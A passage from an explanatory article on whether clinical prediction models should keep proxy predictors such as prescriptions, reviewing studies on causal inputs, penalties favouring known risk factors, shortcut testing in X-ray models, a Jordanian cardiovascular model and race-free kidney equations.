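The comparison also doesn't separate causes from proxies very well. For deaths in intensive care, the five causal inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so the causal model included nothing about the illness that led to admission. The arguably causal group for the same task included care-process data on whether staff had taken each measurement in a given hour and how long ago they last took it. For readmission, the arguably causal group included changes in the patient's diabetes drugs.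 A developer can't use either comparison to decide whether to drop a prescription from a model because it might be a proxy.

The paper measures accuracy as the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. Its conclusions were the same with balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight, but neither measure shows whether the predicted risks were right.

### Disputed causes and mild shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply to these findings in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined the three tasks in which causal inputs did worst: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. Many inputs classed as causal, such as race and place of birth for income, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between populations. A complete causal mechanism should not change, so they conclude that either the classification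 was wrong or unrecorded causes had distorted the relationship. For many non-causal inputs the relationship hardly changed, so a model could safely use them.

Nastl and Hardt had anticipated part of this criticism in the original study. They repeated the tests after removing one causal input at a time, and after adding one input at a time to the arguably causal group. They also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. The successful subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is among the clearest causes in the study. These checks make it unlikely that one misclassified input explains the results, but they don't address causes missing from the data.

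Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation to show when the causal model wins. They generated the outcome with the formula

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r is a set of other inputs, and s is 1 in the training data. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all inputs did better. When s was −1, so that the other inputs pointed the wrong way, the model with x alone did better.

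The formula also shows how large the change must be. Suppose the inputs are independent and on the same scale, the noise has a variance of 1, and B is the sum of the squared weights in b. With plenty of training data, the average squared error is

- with all inputs, 1 + (1 − s)²B
- with x alone, 1 + s²B

The two are equal when s is 0.5, so dropping the other inputs helps only once they have lost more than half of their original influence. The label "non-causal" is only a convention here, because r affects y directly in this simulation. The result depends on whether the inputs are stable, and an unstable cause would harm predictions just as much.

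Most of the health tasks may have had changes too mild to reach that point. Childhood lead, high blood pressure and diabetes had the three lowest values of all 16 tasks on Nastl and Hardt's measure of how much the link between inputs and outcome changed. Both sides accept the theory and doubt that ordinary datasets meet its conditions, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. A developer needs data from a second setting to select inputs for their stability, and could use those data to test the whole model instead.

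A second response explains why proxies might help in a new population. Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, which affect both the inputs and the outcome but are missing from the data. If a hidden condition U becomes more common, the relationship between the recorded inputs X and the outcome Y can change even though no mechanism has. What stays the same is the relationship once U is known:

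P(X, Y | U) is equal in both populations

In their simulation, a model that used only X predicted lower outcomes as X rose, although the outcome rose with X within every population. Adding an input with information about U improved predictions in new populations.

This is a good argument for keeping the drug if the model will be used at the third hospital described earlier, where the condition is twice as common but doctors prescribe as they do at hospital A. It fails for hospital B because the equation includes the drug in X, and so assumes that doctors everywhere give it to the same share of patients with the condition and the same share of those without. A proxy for a hidden condition protects a model against changes in how common the condition is only if the relationship between the proxy and the condition stays the same.

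Some of the same researchers later wrote *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that boosted trees cope with such hidden changes better than many methods designed for them. But even a better algorithm cannot infer how hospital B prescribes from hospital A's data alone.

### A penalty that favours known risk factors

Developers can also keep every input but make the model prefer recognised risk factors when several inputs carry the same information. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) propose a way to do this in *Learning Credible Models*. An expert first marks each input as a known risk factor or not. The algorithm then chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a multiple of this penalty:

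U + √(U² + K²)

U is the sum of the absolute weights on the unmarked inputs, and K² is the sum of the squared weights on the known risk factors. Developers choose the multiple, as they do in LASSO.

Suppose two columns are identical, one a known risk factor and the other not, and the best predictions need a total weight of 1. The model predicts equally well however it divides the weight, so the penalty decides:

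| Division of the weight | LASSO | Ridge (squared weights) | Wang's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the known risk factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on each | 1 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| All on the other input | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When a known risk factor is strongly correlated with another input, small accidents of the data determine which one LASSO keeps, while ridge regression splits the weight between them. Wang's penalty is lowest when the known risk factor takes all the weight. An input not marked as a known risk factor can still receive weight if it improves the predictions enough, so the method doesn't exclude new discoveries.

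In both simulated and real data, Wang and colleagues found that their models relied more on known risk factors than models with other penalties did. In a large task that involved ranking hospital patients by risk, the model's most heavily weighted inputs overlapped substantially with the risk factors clinicians recognise, and the model still predicted well.

That result shows agreement with experts, which should make a model easier to explain, but it doesn't show how the model would perform at another hospital. At hospital A, the penalty would move weight from the drug to the imperfect diagnosis code, which would help if prescribing later changed a lot. The penalty would have no effect if the code were missing, because there would be no known risk factor to move the weight to.

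The penalty also depends on the size of a weight, not its sign. An expert would surely mark asthma as a risk factor in pneumonia, and the penalty would then make it easier for asthma to keep its misleading negative weight. Someone would still have to find that term and edit it, as proposed for the additive model.

### Testing whether a model depends on a hidden attribute

A column is easy to drop from a table, but an X-ray has no column for the patient's age or the scanner. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a method for such cases in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, to find out whether a model's use of age made it less accurate for some age groups than for others.

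Their network detected a disease and predicted the patient's age. During training, errors on each task changed the network's weights, and the researchers multiplied the changes from the age task by a factor. A large positive factor made the network store more information about age, and a large negative one removed that information. They trained five models with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125.

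For each model, the researchers measured how well its internal features predicted age and how much its rates of true and false positives varied with age. If the models whose features predicted age less well were consistently fairer, age was acting as a shortcut.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays labelled for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They also removed selected images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion in the data.

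| Training images | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models worse at predicting age were fairer. The test found strong dependence where the researchers had created it and none where they had removed the link. The AUROC was highest for the most biased images, so a developer who judged by AUROC alone would have chosen the worst model.

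The amount of age information in a network was a poor guide to the harm. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age when the training images were balanced and by 47% when they were biased. So although the networks in the X-ray studies described earlier could identify the hospital or scanner almost perfectly, that does not prove that their diagnoses depended on it.

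Removing the shortcut does not always reduce accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that, for detecting an enlarged heart, models with less information about race were fairer and could be just as accurate. In a skin model, acne detection varied greatly with age, but changing the amount of age information made no significant difference (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). They conclude that something other than a shortcut caused the problem. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because they did attribute the original effusion result to a shortcut, and the correlation there was only slightly stronger (−0.22, p = 0.02).

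The method requires a record of the suspect attribute and examines one attribute at a time. It measures fairness within a dataset rather than transfer to other datasets. A developer could adapt it by replacing age with the scanner and measuring each model's accuracy on another hospital's images. For a drug recorded in tabular data, it is simpler to fit the model with and without the drug and compare the two versions at a second hospital.

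### When a prescription is the best record available

The strongest reason for keeping a proxy is that the record contains nothing better. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Jordan's national record system, which covered about 600,000 people. Diagnosis codes were incomplete, many laboratory results were missing, and nobody had systematically recorded smoking or body mass index.

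Dispensing records were more reliable than diagnosis codes because, according to the paper, the Ministry of Health dispenses long-term drugs only when the relevant condition is documented. A dispensed drug can therefore confirm a diagnosis that the codes omit. The researchers used blood-pressure drugs as a sign of treated hypertension, lipid-lowering drugs as a sign of abnormal cholesterol, and drugs such as sildenafil as a sign of erectile dysfunction, which can be an early symptom of arterial disease.

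The final model, JoRisk, predicts new cardiovascular disease within five years, and its most influential input was lipid-lowering treatment. Its AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.776 on the same patients for a model using only age, sex and one blood pressure reading. The improvement is clear (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.042 to 0.096), but we can't attribute all of it to the drug predictors, because JoRisk also used several diagnoses and the variation in each patient's blood pressure, and the study did not test a version without the drug predictors.

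Moshawih and colleagues write that the medication and blood-pressure proxies "improved transportability", and their conclusion mentions external testing, but they did not test the model on an external group. They divided one group of 4,672 patients at random, fitted the model to 80% of them and tested it on the other 935. Some earlier versions had a further "unseen" tenth, also from the same group. Elsewhere they acknowledge that this is internal validation and that JoRisk needs testing on independent patients before anyone uses it.

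Such a test is more urgent because half of the 4,672 patients had cardiovascular disease by design, compared with about 5% of the patients who had complete laboratory results. If the true rate were 5% and the sampling depended only on the outcome, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% would have an actual risk of about 5%, and one with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 17%. The model's reported calibration therefore holds only for a population in which half the people develop the disease.

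The timing of the prescriptions is also uncertain. The researchers excluded people with earlier cardiovascular disease and aimed to keep events in the right order, but they describe drug use over the whole study period, from 2018 to 2022, without a clear cut-off at the first event. Doctors commonly start a statin after a heart attack. If the data included any of those prescriptions, statin use would partly reflect the outcome it was supposed to predict.

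Using these proxies is still reasonable within Jordan's public system, where the ministry's rule ties each drug to a diagnosis. They would probably be less reliable elsewhere, for example in private clinics that prescribe more freely. A change to the rule could also make them less reliable in the public system, so the hospitals would need to monitor the rule for changes.

### Replacing race in kidney equations

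Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The CKD-EPI research group's 2009 equation multiplied this estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the group's data had faster filtration on average than others with the same creatinine level. Many people attributed the difference to muscle mass, but race is a poor proxy for an individual's muscle mass.

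In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared estimates from several equations with directly measured kidney filtration in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
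| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, leaving out the race multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

Deleting the multiplier without refitting the equation confined the error to Black patients. Refitting the equation without race split the error almost evenly between Black patients and others, but the gap between the groups was still more than twice as large as with race included. An estimate that is too high can delay a referral or a place on a transplant list, while one that is too low can lead to unnecessary restrictions on drugs. The equations were similar by a broader measure, with at least 85% of estimates in each group within 30% of the measured value.

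Race-free equations that used both creatinine and cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, were more accurate than those that used creatinine alone, and their errors differed less between racial groups. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended the new creatinine equation and wider use of cystatin C. Cystatin C is also imperfect, since steroid treatment can raise it, but unlike race it is measured in the individual patient.

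### Matching the choice to the use

Developers who find a suspicious predictor can drop it, replace it, reduce its weight or keep it. Dropping it is safest if they also check which other inputs take over its signal, as the disease count could for asthma. A replacement usually costs more, because someone has to collect the new measurement. Reducing the weight needs a good alternative already in the record, and keeping the predictor requires continued checks that it still means the same thing. Which of these is best depends on what the model is for:

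| Intended use | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting beds at the same hospital | Keep the proxy and monitor it | Staff decisions help determine the outcome |
| Alerting doctors to unsuspected illness | Drop their orders, and test the model before they suspect it | The order repeats what they already think |
| Estimating risk at other hospitals | Replace the proxy if possible, otherwise compare versions with and without it there | Prescribing and testing habits differ |
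| Deciding whether to start or stop a drug | Estimate the effect of the drug separately | No choice of predictors makes a weight a treatment effect |

Two recent guidelines cover part of this decision. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of what to report about a prediction model. It includes how developers chose the initial predictors, whether they narrowed the list before fitting the model, how and when staff measured each predictor, which treatments patients received, and how the developers handled those treatments in the analysis. If developers reported all of this fully, a reader who knew what to look for could identify most of the proxies described here.

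PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps reviewers judge a model's quality and risk of bias. Its questions about predictors include whether researchers defined and assessed them the same way for everyone, and whether the predictors will be available when someone uses the model. Earlier antibiotic orders are available to a sepsis alarm, and hospital A's drug has the same definition for every patient, so both could pass. Neither guideline requires predictors to be causes, which is sensible for a prediction tool. To find a proxy, a reviewer also has to ask why each patient received the drug or test, and whether doctors at the next hospital would have had the same reason.
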